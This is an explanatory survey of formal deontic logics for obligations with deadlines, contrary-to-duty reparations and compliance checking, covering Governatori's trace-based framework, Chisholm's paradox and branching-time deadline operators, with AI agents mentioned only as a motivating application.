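# Formal languages for obligations with deadlines and reparations, and their use in checking compliance

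## What a language of duties has to express

Formal languages for obligations are notations, with exact rules of interpretation, for writing down what a party must do, by when, and what it owes if it fails. They grew out of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation and permission. Computer scientists used them to model contracts, and later to check automatically whether the procedures of a bank or a telephone company comply with regulations. The newest are policy languages for AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps in carrying out a task.

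Most of the software that governs such programs only decides permissions. It receives a request, such as to read a file or send a payment, and answers permit or deny. Suppose it permits an agent to take a customer's deposit for a repair. The agent (or the firm that runs it) then owes the customer, say, a receipt today, the repair by Friday, and the deposit back if the repair isn't done by then. The permit decision doesn't record any of these duties. Adding more permit-or-deny rules would not help much, because a party breaks a duty to act by doing nothing, so the system receives no request it could refuse when the deadline passes.

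*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes obligations from permissions by whether they can be violated. Permissions cannot be, so they matter to compliance only indirectly, as evidence that no contrary obligation exists. An obligation binds a party, who can breach it. After a breach, the process remains consistent and continues, with the violation on record and often with new obligations that result from it.

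### The parts of a duty

Clause 8.2.1 of the Australian telecommunications code of 2012, which Governatori quotes and analyses, illustrates most of what a language of duties has to express. A supplier that receives a complaint by email has to acknowledge it within two working days. The supplier is the *bearer* of the obligation, the party that owes it. Receipt of the email brings the obligation *into force*, which means that it binds from then on. The *deadline* is the end of the second working day. A deadline can be a clock time, as here, or an event such as the start of a wedding. Sending the acknowledgement *discharges* the obligation, which means that it fulfils and ends it. If the supplier has sent nothing by the deadline, that is a *violation*. To find violations, a computer needs an ordered record of the steps in the case, usually called a *trace*.

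A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is one that applies only because its bearer has broken another obligation. If fulfilling it makes up for the breach, it is a *reparation* (Governatori's word is compensation). He gives the example of the deed by which contributors assign their work to the YAWL Foundation. A contributor who breaches the warranties in one clause must, under the next, indemnify the foundation for its losses. Other contrary-to-duty obligations do not make up for the breach, such as a firm's duty to report its own breach to a regulator.

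Some languages have a keyword for nearly every one of these parts. In Legalese's *Module A2*, part of the documentation for the contract language L4, the template for a simple deadline uses PARTY for the bearer, MUST for the act, WITHIN for the deadline, HENCE for what follows if the party performs and LEST for what follows if it does not. The drafter still has to specify whether an act done before the duty arose counts, whether the party still owes the act after the deadline, and whether one lapse is enough for a breach or the party has the whole period in which to comply.

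### State and Force

Governatori answers these questions with two functions on a trace. He starts from a business process, drawn as a flowchart of tasks. If task A is followed either by C alone or by B and then D and E in either order, the process has three traces: ⟨A, C⟩, ⟨A, B, D, E⟩ and ⟨A, B, E, D⟩. He annotates each task with *literals* (simple statements or their negations) that describe what the task brings about.

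For a trace t and a step number n, State(t, n) is the set of literals that hold after step n, and Force(t, n) is the set of literals that are obligatory at step n. For example, the literal "the supplier has acknowledged the complaint" is in Force while the supplier owes the acknowledgement, and in State once it is true. Checking compliance means comparing the two sets along the trace, and the type of obligation determines which steps to compare.

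A *punctual* obligation o is in force at only one step n, and is violated if o is missing from State(t, n). Under clause 8.2.1, a supplier must immediately acknowledge a complaint made in person or by telephone. Governatori reads this obligation as punctual because the acknowledgement has to happen within the task of receiving the complaint.

An *achievement* obligation is in force from step n to step m, and doing o once is enough to fulfil it. The bearer violates it only if o is missing from State(t, k) at every step k with n ≤ k ≤ m. The duty to acknowledge an emailed complaint has this form. It is also *non-preemptive*, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. If an obligation is *preemptive*, early performance counts, so the bearer violates it only if o is missing at every step k ≤ m, including those before the obligation came into force. Governatori's example is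 a provision of Australia's 2006 anti-money-laundering act that lets a person report a movement of cash at any time before the cash moves.

A *maintenance* obligation is also in force from n to m, but the bearer has to comply at every step, so it is violated if o is missing from State(t, k) for any k in that interval. Most prohibitions work this way, because Governatori treats a prohibition of A as an obligation of not-A. For example, another paragraph of clause 8.2.1 forbids the supplier to take credit management action over a disputed amount while it knows that the complaint about that amount is unresolved and under investigation. A single demand sent during that period is a breach.

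The distinction between preemptive and non-preemptive duties depends on the modeller's choice of literals as well as on the formulas. In *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen have the literals of each new task join the existing set and remove only those that contradict them. The result of an early act therefore stays in State and is still there at step n when the duty begins, so an act done too soon would count as meeting a non-preemptive obligation. To avoid this, the modeller has to choose literals that record the act itself, at the step where it happens, rather than its lasting result. Each complaint also needs its own literal, or an acknowledgement sent last month for one complaint will discharge the duty that arises today for another.

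The last variant is the *perdurant* obligation, which stays in force after its deadline is missed. Formally, it is in force from n to m, and there is a step k strictly between the two such that o is missing from State(t, j) at every j ≤ k. The bearer is in breach from k and remains bound until m. Taken literally, the published formula accepts any intermediate step as k, so a supplier who acknowledged a complaint on time but not at the first opportunity would be in breach. Governatori's explanation shows that k is meant to be the deadline, and anyone implementing the definition has to fix it there. The formula also covers steps before n, back to the beginning of the trace, so as written it suits preemptive duties. For an acknowledgement, j should start at n.

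Governatori calls the classification exhaustive, and it seems to be so for how long a duty binds and what a violation does to it, but it leaves out the parties. His definition of an obligation mentions a bearer, yet Force returns only a set of contents, with no record of who owes them or to whom. This does little harm within one company's process. With two contracting parties, or several agents sharing a task, the modeller has to write the names into the literals by hand.

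### A late acknowledgement, step by step

Governatori reads the duty to acknowledge complaints in clause 8.2.1 as perdurant. The main clause imposes the duty itself and the sub-clauses set the deadlines, so a supplier that misses the two-day deadline still has to acknowledge the complaint. The trace below follows this duty in a case where the supplier is late.

| Step | What happens | New in State | Acknowledgement in Force? | Supplier's position |
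|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier sends a bill | billed | no | owes no acknowledgement |
| 2 | Customer emails a complaint | complaint received | yes | owes it |
| 3 | Supplier opens a case file | file open | yes | owes it |
| 4 | Second working day ends | time up | yes | in breach, still owes it |
| 5 | Supplier acknowledges | acknowledged | yes | discharges it, late |
| 6 | Supplier proposes a refund | refund proposed | no | owes no acknowledgement |

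Here n is 2, the deadline k is 4 and m is 5. The check at step 4 covers steps 2, 3 and 4, and it records a violation because State contains no acknowledgement at any of them. The obligation stays in Force, so the acknowledgement at step 5 can still discharge it. If the duty had been non-perdurant, it would have left Force after step 4, and the acknowledgement at step 5 would have discharged nothing. If the customer had telephoned, the punctual duty would have been in force only at step 2, and the breach would have occurred then.

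The late acknowledgement ends the duty without erasing the violation. Governatori distinguishes *strong compliance*, where a trace contains no violation, from *weak compliance*, where the bearer has repaired every violation. He defines weak compliance using a function Comp, which maps an obligation to the set of obligations that compensate for violating it. A violation counts as repaired when the bearer has violated none of the obligations in that set, or has repaired any that it did violate. The definition is recursive, so a reparation can have reparations of its own. Formal Contract Language, the rule language Governatori uses in the same paper, writes these as ordered chains. The acknowledgement clause attaches no reparation to lateness, so on Governatori's reading the trace above seems to fail even weak compliance, although the supplier eventually did everything the clause requires. If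 a drafter instead encoded the late acknowledgement as the reparation for missing the two-day deadline, the same trace would be weakly compliant. The verdict therefore depends on the encoding, and nothing in the clause determines which encoding to use.

Step 4 also needs attention, because nobody acts in it. The model counts steps, not days, and Colombo Tosatto and colleagues say that the deadlines in their version are conditions on states rather than clock times. Someone has to insert the end of the second working day into the trace as a separate event, and working out when it falls requires legal rules. Complaint handling has since moved into a binding rule of the Australian communications regulator, ACMA's *Telecommunications (Consumer Complaints Handling) Industry Standard 2018* (2018), which keeps the two-day limit for email. Under that standard, a working day excludes public holidays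 at the consumer's location, so two identical emails sent at the same minute from different Australian states can have different deadlines.

That standard also contains a duty that the vocabulary so far does not quite cover. As first made, it required a provider that did not reasonably believe it could resolve a complaint within 15 working days to tell the customer, within that period, the cause of the delay and the new timeframe. ACMA's *How telcos must handle complaints*, the regulator's current guidance, keeps the duty to warn and gives ten working days for proposing a resolution. The duty to warn arises when the provider expects to miss a deadline, before anything has been breached, so it is not a contrary-to-duty obligation. The state can hold a literal for that expectation, but only if some task in the process produces it.

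### The typology of 2007

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) had earlier approached the same questions using clock times instead of steps. It starts from a gap in existing logics, which could express that something must happen before a deadline but not what happens to the duty afterwards. For example, a customer who misses the date on an invoice still has to pay, but a baker who misses the wedding need not deliver the cake the next day, because the guests have no more use for it.

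The paper sorts deadlines by four parameters: whether the rule is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether it carries an explicit sanction, and whether it persists after the deadline. Of the 16 combinations, seven make no sense, mostly because permissions and maintenance obligations end at their deadline by definition. The paper gives an example of each of the other nine, such as a customer's right to return goods within 30 days, which is a permission that lapses. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* later tested the classification on a lease.

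In the invoice example, the deadline sets when the obligation to pay is checked, but does not end it. The first rule creates an obligation with no end date when the customer receives the invoice on day 0. A second rule terminates the obligation the instant after payment. A third derives a violation if the obligation still holds on day 31. A customer who pays on day 20 has no obligation from day 21, so the third rule derives no violation. A customer who has not paid by day 31 is in violation, and a fourth rule adds an obligation to pay a fine while the original debt continues.

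The two approaches treat maintenance obligations differently. Governatori and colleagues (2007) give the example of a bank customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days but goes overdrawn on day 20. Under their rules, the obligation continues through day 30, and each day of the overdraft is a violation. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues end a maintenance obligation at the first state that violates it, and it applies again only if something triggers it anew. The customer has then committed one breach and no longer has a duty to restore the balance. The 2007 treatment seems the better default for most prohibitions, because a party that has leaked one confidential document should still have a duty not to leak the next.

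### Before, during and after the run

State can be compared with Force before, during or after a run of the process, and the timing affects what the comparison can establish.

Before a process is used, a checker can generate traces from its model. The process is *fully compliant* if every trace complies and *partially compliant* if at least one does. This catches faults before they cause harm, but it can take a lot of computation. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether at least one compliant trace exists is NP-complete, even for simple processes without loops. No known method avoids worst-case running times that grow exponentially with the size of the process.

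During a run the trace is unfinished, and how soon a verdict is possible depends on the type of obligation. A *monitor* is a program that reports violations in a running system. It can report the breach of a maintenance obligation at the first bad step, but can confirm that the bearer met the obligation only when the period ends. For an achievement obligation, it can confirm success at once but must wait for the deadline to report failure. An *enforcer* prevents violations by blocking or causing actions. A permission system is an enforcer that can only block actions, which works well enough for prohibitions, but to enforce the acknowledgement duty, an enforcer would have to send the acknowledgement itself.

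An audit replays a finished log with the same method, so no duty is left pending for want of later steps.

According to Governatori, how much of this an organisation needs depends on how its work gets done. If a workflow engine faithfully executes a model that passed the check at design time, later monitoring and auditing may be unnecessary. If people carry out the tasks and decide for themselves what to do when, the checked model is only a blueprint. Some activities fall between these cases because they have no fixed model but their events are logged. For these, he proposes treating each logged event as a task and computing State and Force from the events. An AI agent that picks its own next action is closest to this last case, since there is no flowchart from which to generate its traces. The log then has to record more than the agent's actions. In the complaint case, a log of actions alone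 would go straight from opening the file to sending the acknowledgement. Without timestamps or an entry for the end of the second working day, an auditor would find no violation.

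## Chisholm's example and duties that arise from a breach

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who neglects a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), this puzzle and others like it established deontic logic as a field separate from the logic of necessity and possibility. It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
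2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 1 states the duty that Jones breaks, and sentence 3 states a contrary-to-duty obligation. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Yet the best-known logic of obligation cannot represent them without making them inconsistent or making one follow from another.

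### The contradiction

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic, and Op means that p is obligatory. Three of its principles matter here:

- K: if O(p → q) and Op, then Oq.
- No conflicts: if Op, then not O¬p.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is Op.

The arrow is the "if" of propositional logic, so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", deriving the contradiction takes seven lines.

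| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(g → t) | sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬g | sentence 4 |
| 5 | Ot | lines 1 and 2, by K |
| 6 | O¬t | lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O¬t | line 5, by no conflicts |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other.

O stands in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but inside it in line 3. Translating both conditionals the same way removes the contradiction, but then one sentence follows from another. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), sentence 3 follows from sentence 1, because g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem of propositional logic, and necessitation and K then yield O(¬g → ¬t) from Og. The same steps also yield O(¬g → t), so the new formula gives Jones no guidance if he stays at home. If line 2 instead becomes g → Ot, sentence 2 follows from ¬g, the fact that Jones does not go, because a conditional whose "if"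 part is false counts as true.

Giving up the no-conflicts principle doesn't help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that Ot and O¬t together still imply Or for every r, so one lapse would make everything obligatory. The same article uses a different example to describe a further problem, the "pragmatic oddity". On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and if you let her down you ought to apologise on Saturday. Once it is true that you won't help, the logic yields a duty both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

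The problem comes from how the logic interprets O. It divides possible worlds (complete ways things could be) into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and Op is true when p holds in every acceptable world. Jones goes in every acceptable world. Sentence 3 compares two ways of staying at home, both unacceptable, and the logic cannot rank one above the other.

### Conditional duties and ranked outcomes

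Many logicians responded by giving conditional duties an operator of their own. O(q | p) means that q is obligatory if p, and it takes two propositions at once instead of combining O with an arrow. An unconditional duty Oq is then the special case in which p is a logical truth. What remains is to decide when a conditional duty yields an unconditional one, and there are two candidate rules:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer Oq.
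- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q | p), infer Oq.

Factual detachment gives Jones a duty not to tell, because he does not go, while deontic detachment gives him a duty to tell, because he ought to go. A logic that allows both rules without restriction therefore derives the contradiction again.

Bengt Hansson's semantics of 1969 keeps deontic detachment. It replaces the division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds with a ranking, and O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds. For Jones, the ranking could run as follows:

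1. He goes and tells them.
2. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
3. He goes without telling them.
4. He tells them he is coming and stays at home.

He goes in the best world overall. He tells them in the best world where he goes, and he doesn't tell them in the best world where he stays at home. All three duties are therefore true together, and they are consistent with the fact that he stays at home. The duties are also independent of each other. For example, swapping outcomes 2 and 4 makes sentence 3 false but leaves the other two duties true.

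Factual detachment fails on this account, because Jones's staying at home does not change which worlds are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what use a conditional duty is if its condition can come true without any duty following. This objection seems serious for compliance, because a supplier that has missed a deadline needs to know what it owes now. Supporters of the ranking often answer by restricting the rule so that Oq follows from O(q | p) only once p is settled, meaning nobody can avoid it any longer.

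### Dates, and the gentle murder

If what is settled depends on the time, duties can naturally be given dates. In the promise example, your duty on Monday is to help on Friday and so have nothing to apologise for. By Saturday your failure is settled and your duty is to apologise. The two duties don't conflict because they are in force at different times. Daniel Rönnedal's 2018 logic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in detail, combines such dates with conditional obligation. In most commercial cases, a payment or repair likewise follows a missed deadline.

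The restricted rule fits Chisholm's own example less well. Jones would normally tell his neighbours before setting out. At that point he can still go, so his staying at home is not settled, and he has no duty under the rule to keep quiet.

James Forrester's 1984 example is even harder to resolve. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he ought to kill him gently. Smith does kill him, so factual detachment yields a duty to kill gently. Killing gently entails killing, so by necessitation and K Smith has a duty to kill, which contradicts his duty not to. Giving the two duties different dates does not resolve the conflict, because the gentle killing would itself be the breach. Until Smith kills Jones he can still avoid killing him, and ought to, and once he has done it he can no longer do it gently.

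Ranking the possible worlds works better. Those without a killing come first, those with a gentle killing next, and those with a brutal killing last. Under this ranking, Smith ought not to kill, he ought to be gentle if he kills, and a gentle killing is still forbidden. Workplace rules can have the same structure. If staff must not email client records, and must encrypt any that they do email, the breach and the secondary duty concern the same act and therefore the same step of the trace.

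### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to cover all these cases in one logic. In their 2002 version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the conditional duty O(B/A) yields an *actual* obligation to do B if A is fixed given the decisions people have made, and an *ideal* obligation if A would be fixed whatever they decided. In both cases, B and not-B must still be possible. Under this condition, once Smith in Forrester's example has decided to kill, being gentle can be an actual obligation, but killing cannot, because the killing is already fixed.

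Suppose you have decided not to help your friend on Friday, although you still could. The logic then yields an ideal obligation to help and not to apologise, and an actual obligation to apologise. These don't contradict each other, because they use different operators. Carmo and Jones also set nine requirements for any solution, including that the logic can represent that a violation has occurred and can handle cases without times or actions.

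The encyclopedia article objects that a person could lose an actual duty merely by deciding not to fulfil it. You can change your mind until Friday, and it seems you still ought to help. The objection is a good one, and it would apply to a firm that decides on Monday to ignore a complaint it must answer by Tuesday. A compliance checker can avoid the problem by treating only what is already in the trace as fixed.

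Carmo and Jones revised the logic several times, most recently in 2022. They changed the conditions on a function that assigns to each context (a set of possible worlds) the propositions that are obligatory in it. In the 1997 version, if two propositions were each obligatory in a context, their conjunction was also obligatory, even if they excluded each other. In the 2022 version, this holds only if the two can be true together in that context.

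The revised logic still has an unwelcome consequence, as Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proves. The proof needs three of the conditions:

- Condition (b): whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds of that context it includes.
- Condition (e): what is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
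- Condition (f): what is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the two combined.

His example is a student whose grade can be A, B, C or D, from best to worst. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. By (b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts, since it picks out only A from A and B, and only C from C and D. By (f), "A or C" is obligatory among all four grades. Suppose the student cannot get an A. By (e), "A or C" is still obligatory among B, C and D, so by (b) the grade ought to be C, even though B is available and better.

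Kjos-Hanssen calls this a limited form of *deontic explosion*, in which a breach makes far too much obligatory. If the grades are replaced with remedies, ranked as repair, full refund, partial refund and nothing, a supplier that cannot repair the goods would be obliged to pay a partial refund instead of a full one. Condition (e) seems to be at fault. On Hansson's ranking, "A or C" is obligatory among the four grades only because A is the best of them. Once A is ruled out, B is the best and "A or C" is no longer obligatory.

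The results are worse for the 1997 system. Kjos-Hanssen proves that once any duty is broken, every outcome still possible becomes obligatory. He also proves that every model of the system with finitely many worlds has either no obligations, only obligations that nobody could break, or exactly one forbidden world, in which case the only duty is to avoid that world. Chisholm's example needs at least two forbidden worlds, because Jones can stay at home with or without telling his neighbours, so the 1997 system cannot represent it. Kjos-Hanssen checked these proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

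### Duties as constraints in a program

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives a much simpler treatment. In answer set programming (ASP), a computer searches for *answer sets*, which are collections of literals that satisfy all the rules of a program. ASP has two kinds of negation. `-go` means that the program can establish that Jones does not go, while `not go` means only that it cannot establish that he does. The obligation to go becomes the constraint `:- not go`, which rejects every answer set that lacks `go`. Gupta and colleagues argue that K, no conflicts and necessitation all hold under this translation, and claim that it resolves the paradoxes of deontic logic.

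As written, the constraint would reject every world in which Jones stays at home, so they drop it whenever the program establishes `-go` by other means. Given that Jones does not go, the program has a single answer set, in which he doesn't go and doesn't tell. The method also handles a case without dates. In this case, there ought to be no dogs, and if there are none, there ought to be no warning signs, but if there are dogs, there ought to be signs. Given that there are dogs, the program derives the signs.

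The contradiction disappears because the program drops the broken duty. If the program leaves open whether Jones goes, it accepts both staying at home without telling and going and telling, and marks neither as a breach. In one variant, the answer set contains a literal, `ignore_obligation`, that could record the breach. In the paper's longer example, about a borrowed car, the corresponding literals depend on excuses, such as the borrower falling ill. If he returns the car late without a listed excuse, the program has no answer set, so an ordinary breach makes it inconsistent. The paper's encoding of Forrester's example has a similar effect. As Gupta and colleagues note, Smith cannot kill in this encoding without killing gently, so he cannot break the secondary duty.

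The encoding also translates O(p → q) and p → Oq into the same constraint. Gupta and colleagues reply that the two formulas differ in the world where one evaluates p, but the constraint does not record which world that is. The encoding looks useful for finding acceptable outcomes, but much less useful for identifying who broke which duty.

### Keeping the broken duty on record

Dropping a duty is correct when an exception overrides it. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*: people ought to return what they borrow, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. The borrower who keeps the weapon has broken no duty and owes no reparation. No such exception applies to Jones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this difference to object to a 1998 proposal by Daniel Bonevac, which reads "if" as a rule with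 exceptions. In the promise example, the proposal yields the duty to apologise but no longer yields the duty not to apologise, so it doesn't show that an apology falls short of what you originally owed.

Other logics do record violations. Alan Ross Anderson defined Op as "necessarily, if not p, then s", where s means that someone has violated a norm. John-Jules Meyer's logic of 1988 uses a similar marker, V, and counts an action as forbidden if performing it leads to a state where V holds. For someone who breaks the promise, Meyer's logic derives both V and the duty to apologise, which is the combination that compliance checking needs. But V does not identify the broken duty, and under Meyer's rules it also persists, so after one forbidden act every later act, including the apology, leads to a state where V holds and therefore counts as forbidden.

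A compliance language therefore has to link each violation to a specific duty and step, keep that record whatever happens later, and derive the secondary duty from it. In Jones's case, the checker records a breach when his time to go runs out, and any duty the breach triggers then takes effect. When the breach and the secondary duty concern the same act, the checker has to apply both duties at the same step. Suppose employees must not email client records, but must encrypt any they do email. An employee who emails encrypted records commits one breach but meets the secondary duty, while one who emails unencrypted records commits two breaches.

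## A branching-time logic for obligations with deadlines

Alan Ross Anderson's definition of duty in terms of violation leaves out time. In 2004, Utrecht University computer scientists Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer added deadlines to it. They wrote O(ρ ≤ δ) for the obligation to bring about ρ no later than δ, where ρ and δ are statements that are true in some states and false in others. For example, ρ could be "the customer has an invoice" and δ "the customer is collecting her bicycle".

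A trace has a single course of events. In *branching time*, each state can have several possible next states, so the possible futures spread out from the present like the branches of a tree. The four authors built on computation tree logic (CTL), which engineers use to verify programs. Only a few of its operators matter here:

- E: in at least one future from here
- A: in every future from here
- p U q: q becomes true now or later, and p holds until then

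Their version of U includes its end point, so p must still hold at the step where q becomes true. The marker Viol is true in states where there is a violation. The definition is then:

O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

In words, if any future reaches the deadline with the duty unmet, a violation is on record at that point. Because U includes its end point, a duty met at the deadline step still counts as met in time.

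### One duty, three futures

Suppose a workshop must invoice a customer before she collects her repaired bicycle. At step 0, the workshop has not sent the invoice and she has not collected the bicycle. The tree has three branches.

| Future | Step 1 | Step 2 | Does the duty require Viol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | workshop sends invoice | customer collects | no |
| Late | customer collects | workshop sends invoice | yes, at step 1 |
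| No deadline | nothing happens | nothing happens, then or ever | no |

Only the late future reaches the deadline without an invoice. If the model has Viol at step 1 of that future, O(ρ ≤ δ) is true at step 0. Otherwise, the formula is false and the workshop has no such duty.

Whether an obligation holds depends on where the markers are, so somebody must first place them, working from a contract or a statute. Existing programs called model checkers can then evaluate the formula, because it is plain CTL.

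### Properties of the operator

A duty implies any weaker duty with the same deadline. For example, if the workshop must send an itemised invoice before collection, it must send an invoice before collection, because a future with no invoice has no itemised invoice.

Two duties with the same deadline do not always merge into a single duty to achieve both results at once. A courier who must be at the depot by six and at a customer's door by six can visit one after the other, and he has no duty to be in both places at the same time. The duties do merge if both results last once achieved, as "invoice sent" and "bicycle cleaned" do. If two such results have not both been achieved by the deadline, at least one was never achieved, and its own duty already requires a violation.

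The duty also persists as long as ρ has not come about. O(ρ ≤ δ) stays true at the next step of every future, because a future that misses the deadline from the next step is the tail of one that misses it from the current step. This persistence isn't automatic in other combinations of time and obligation. *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow* (Broersen and Brunel, 2008) has to modify the semantics of a more standard combination to carry unfulfilled duties forward.

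Persistence guarantees the duty until the workshop meets it or the deadline passes. *Meeting the Deadline*, a companion paper by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, points out that the formula can outlast the deadline, depending on how the modeller words δ. "The customer is collecting her bicycle" is true at only one step, so the duty remains after that step but the workshop cannot break it again. "The customer has collected her bicycle" stays true, so every later step without an invoice requires another violation marker. The second wording comes close to a perdurant obligation.

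In the third future the deadline never comes, so the workshop cannot break its duty there. Dignum and colleagues consider two alternatives, either ruling out obligations with impossible deadlines or requiring the bearer to perform eventually anyway. Under the second, which sounds fairer to the customer, a monitor could never report a breach, because the workshop could always still perform at the next step.

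Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, conclude that duties to achieve something need deadlines, since a seller who owes a receipt at no particular time can always promise to provide it later. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) extends the policy language GUCON. In this extension, as with the 2004 operator, an obligation without a deadline is never violated.

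### Obligations to do what will happen anyway

The four authors found a flaw in their own definition, which makes anything certain to happen before the deadline obligatory. Suppose the workshop's software sends an invoice whenever a repair is finished, and no bicycle can leave before then. In every future, the customer has an invoice before the deadline, which is when she collects her bicycle. O(ρ ≤ δ) is therefore true, even if no law or contract requires an invoice.

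The definition states only what must happen if ρ fails, so it is trivially true when ρ cannot fail. This is mostly harmless for finding breaches, because a spurious duty of this kind can never be broken. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the model to determine what the workshop owes, or who makes a second rule depend on the first duty.

The violation marker can also create spurious duties. Suppose the workshop has lost its licence, so that every handover of a bicycle is a violation. Viol is then true at every collection, and the formula holds for any ρ, including painting the bicycle green. This happens because the definition requires a violation at the deadline but not that the missing invoice caused it.

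Their proposed repair is to add conditions for success. Dignum and colleagues work this out in a version that also names the bearer. It has a separate marker Viol(a) for each agent a, and an operator E_a for "agent a sees to it that", whose result appears one step later. They introduce E_a because of cases like the author who owes the introduction to a paper and never writes it, until an impatient co-author does. The introduction exists, but the person who owed it has not performed. Under the repaired definition, agent a has the obligation only if the following holds in every future:

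- The deadline comes at some step, and a is not in violation before then.
- If a acts before the deadline, a is never in violation afterwards.
- If a does not act before the deadline, a is in violation from the deadline onwards, for good.

This blocks the licence example, because a workshop that sends its invoice and is still in violation no longer fits the definition. But if the workshop invoices in time in every future and never commits any violation, all the conditions hold and the definition still produces the original spurious duty.

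Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, accept a similar consequence as an axiom of their logic of time and agency. Under this axiom, anything that is true no matter how events develop is obligatory for every agent. This extends the necessitation rule of standard deontic logic from logical truths to anything nobody can now prevent.

The repaired definition also has drawbacks. It requires the deadline to come in every future, so because of the third branch of the tree, the workshop has no duty at step 0, even though the customer may well turn up tomorrow. That seems wrong for any deadline that is an event rather than a date. Each agent also has only one marker, so a workshop with two duties cannot meet one and break the other, because it would have to be both never in violation again and permanently in violation. Until violations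 carry more information, the simple definition looks more usable than this one, despite its flaw.

### Clock time

Both definitions express a deadline as a condition on states and include no dates. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that a term such as "within one week after delivery" needs a more powerful language. One of them had already worked on this problem with Kuiper. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper 1997) treated a software agent's agenda as a set of duties, most of them due before a deadline or as soon as possible. *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* (Dignum and Kuiper 1998) then replaced separate time steps with *dense* time, in which there is another moment between any two.

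Dignum and Kuiper found that the definitions for discrete steps do not carry over to dense time. One reason is that the result of the operator E_a appears at the next step, and dense time has no next moment. Actions need a duration instead. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, the obligation to do something becomes, in their dense-time logic, an obligation to keep doing it until it is done. Dignum and Kuiper report that this change lets them define every type of deadline they had for discrete time.

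A model that includes how long actions take can also detect violations earlier. If a repair takes three hours and the workshop has not started it two hours before the deadline, a breach is already certain. Dignum and colleagues note that a model with continuous time could record the violation at that point.

A logic with discrete steps can still count time if each step stands for a fixed length of time. Rong and Ding express a fixed deadline by repeating the operator X, "at the next step". If each step is a day, a duty three days ahead would be written XXX O_a[a]p, where [a]p means that agent a sees to it that p. This formula places the duty on exactly the third day. To let the agent act sooner, the modeller has to add that the duty binds on that day only if the agent has not already fulfilled it.

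Their treatment of open-ended loans has a problem similar to the one with the customer who never comes. A borrower with no fixed date for repaying the principal owes interest each year until he repays it. Rong and Ding write this as U(q, O_a[a]p), where q means that the borrower repays the principal and p that he pays the interest. By their definition of U, the formula is false in any future where the borrower never repays, although that is when the lender most needs the obligation to pay interest. A weaker "until" that can be true even if q never happens would fix this, and their language can express one.

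Rong and Ding prove that their logic is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. They also assume that what an agent ought to do at a given step does not depend on what anyone does at that step. A breach can therefore create a new duty only from the next step on. This assumption works for a missed payment but not for the rule about encrypting wrongly emailed client records.

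Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use real-valued clock times. In their model, actions and changes of state take no time, and nothing changes while time passes. A norm has a trigger, a result to achieve and a period in which to achieve it, so the deadline is the moment of the trigger plus that period. They require that time eventually passes every date, which rules out branches where a deadline never comes.

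The trigger of a relative deadline may continue or recur, so the logic must determine whether the deadline moves. If people must leave a building within ten minutes of an alarm, the deadline should not keep moving while the alarm rings. But if someone announces that everybody has ten minutes to leave, and repeats the announcement two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move by two minutes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk let one application of a norm either block later ones, as with the alarm, or cancel earlier ones, as with the announcement. They forbid endless chains of cancellations, because these would let someone postpone a deadline forever.

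They also record each violation together with its norm and its deadline. In their example, a person has two weeks to pay a 50-euro fine and receives a second 50-euro fine within that time, and the two deadlines distinguish the debts. However, their rule for fulfilment ends every obligation to bring about a result once that result is true, whatever the deadline. If the result is "has paid 50 euros", one payment clears both fines. To prevent this, each fine needs its own literal, as each complaint did, or the logic has to count payments.

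### Recurring duties and their sanctions

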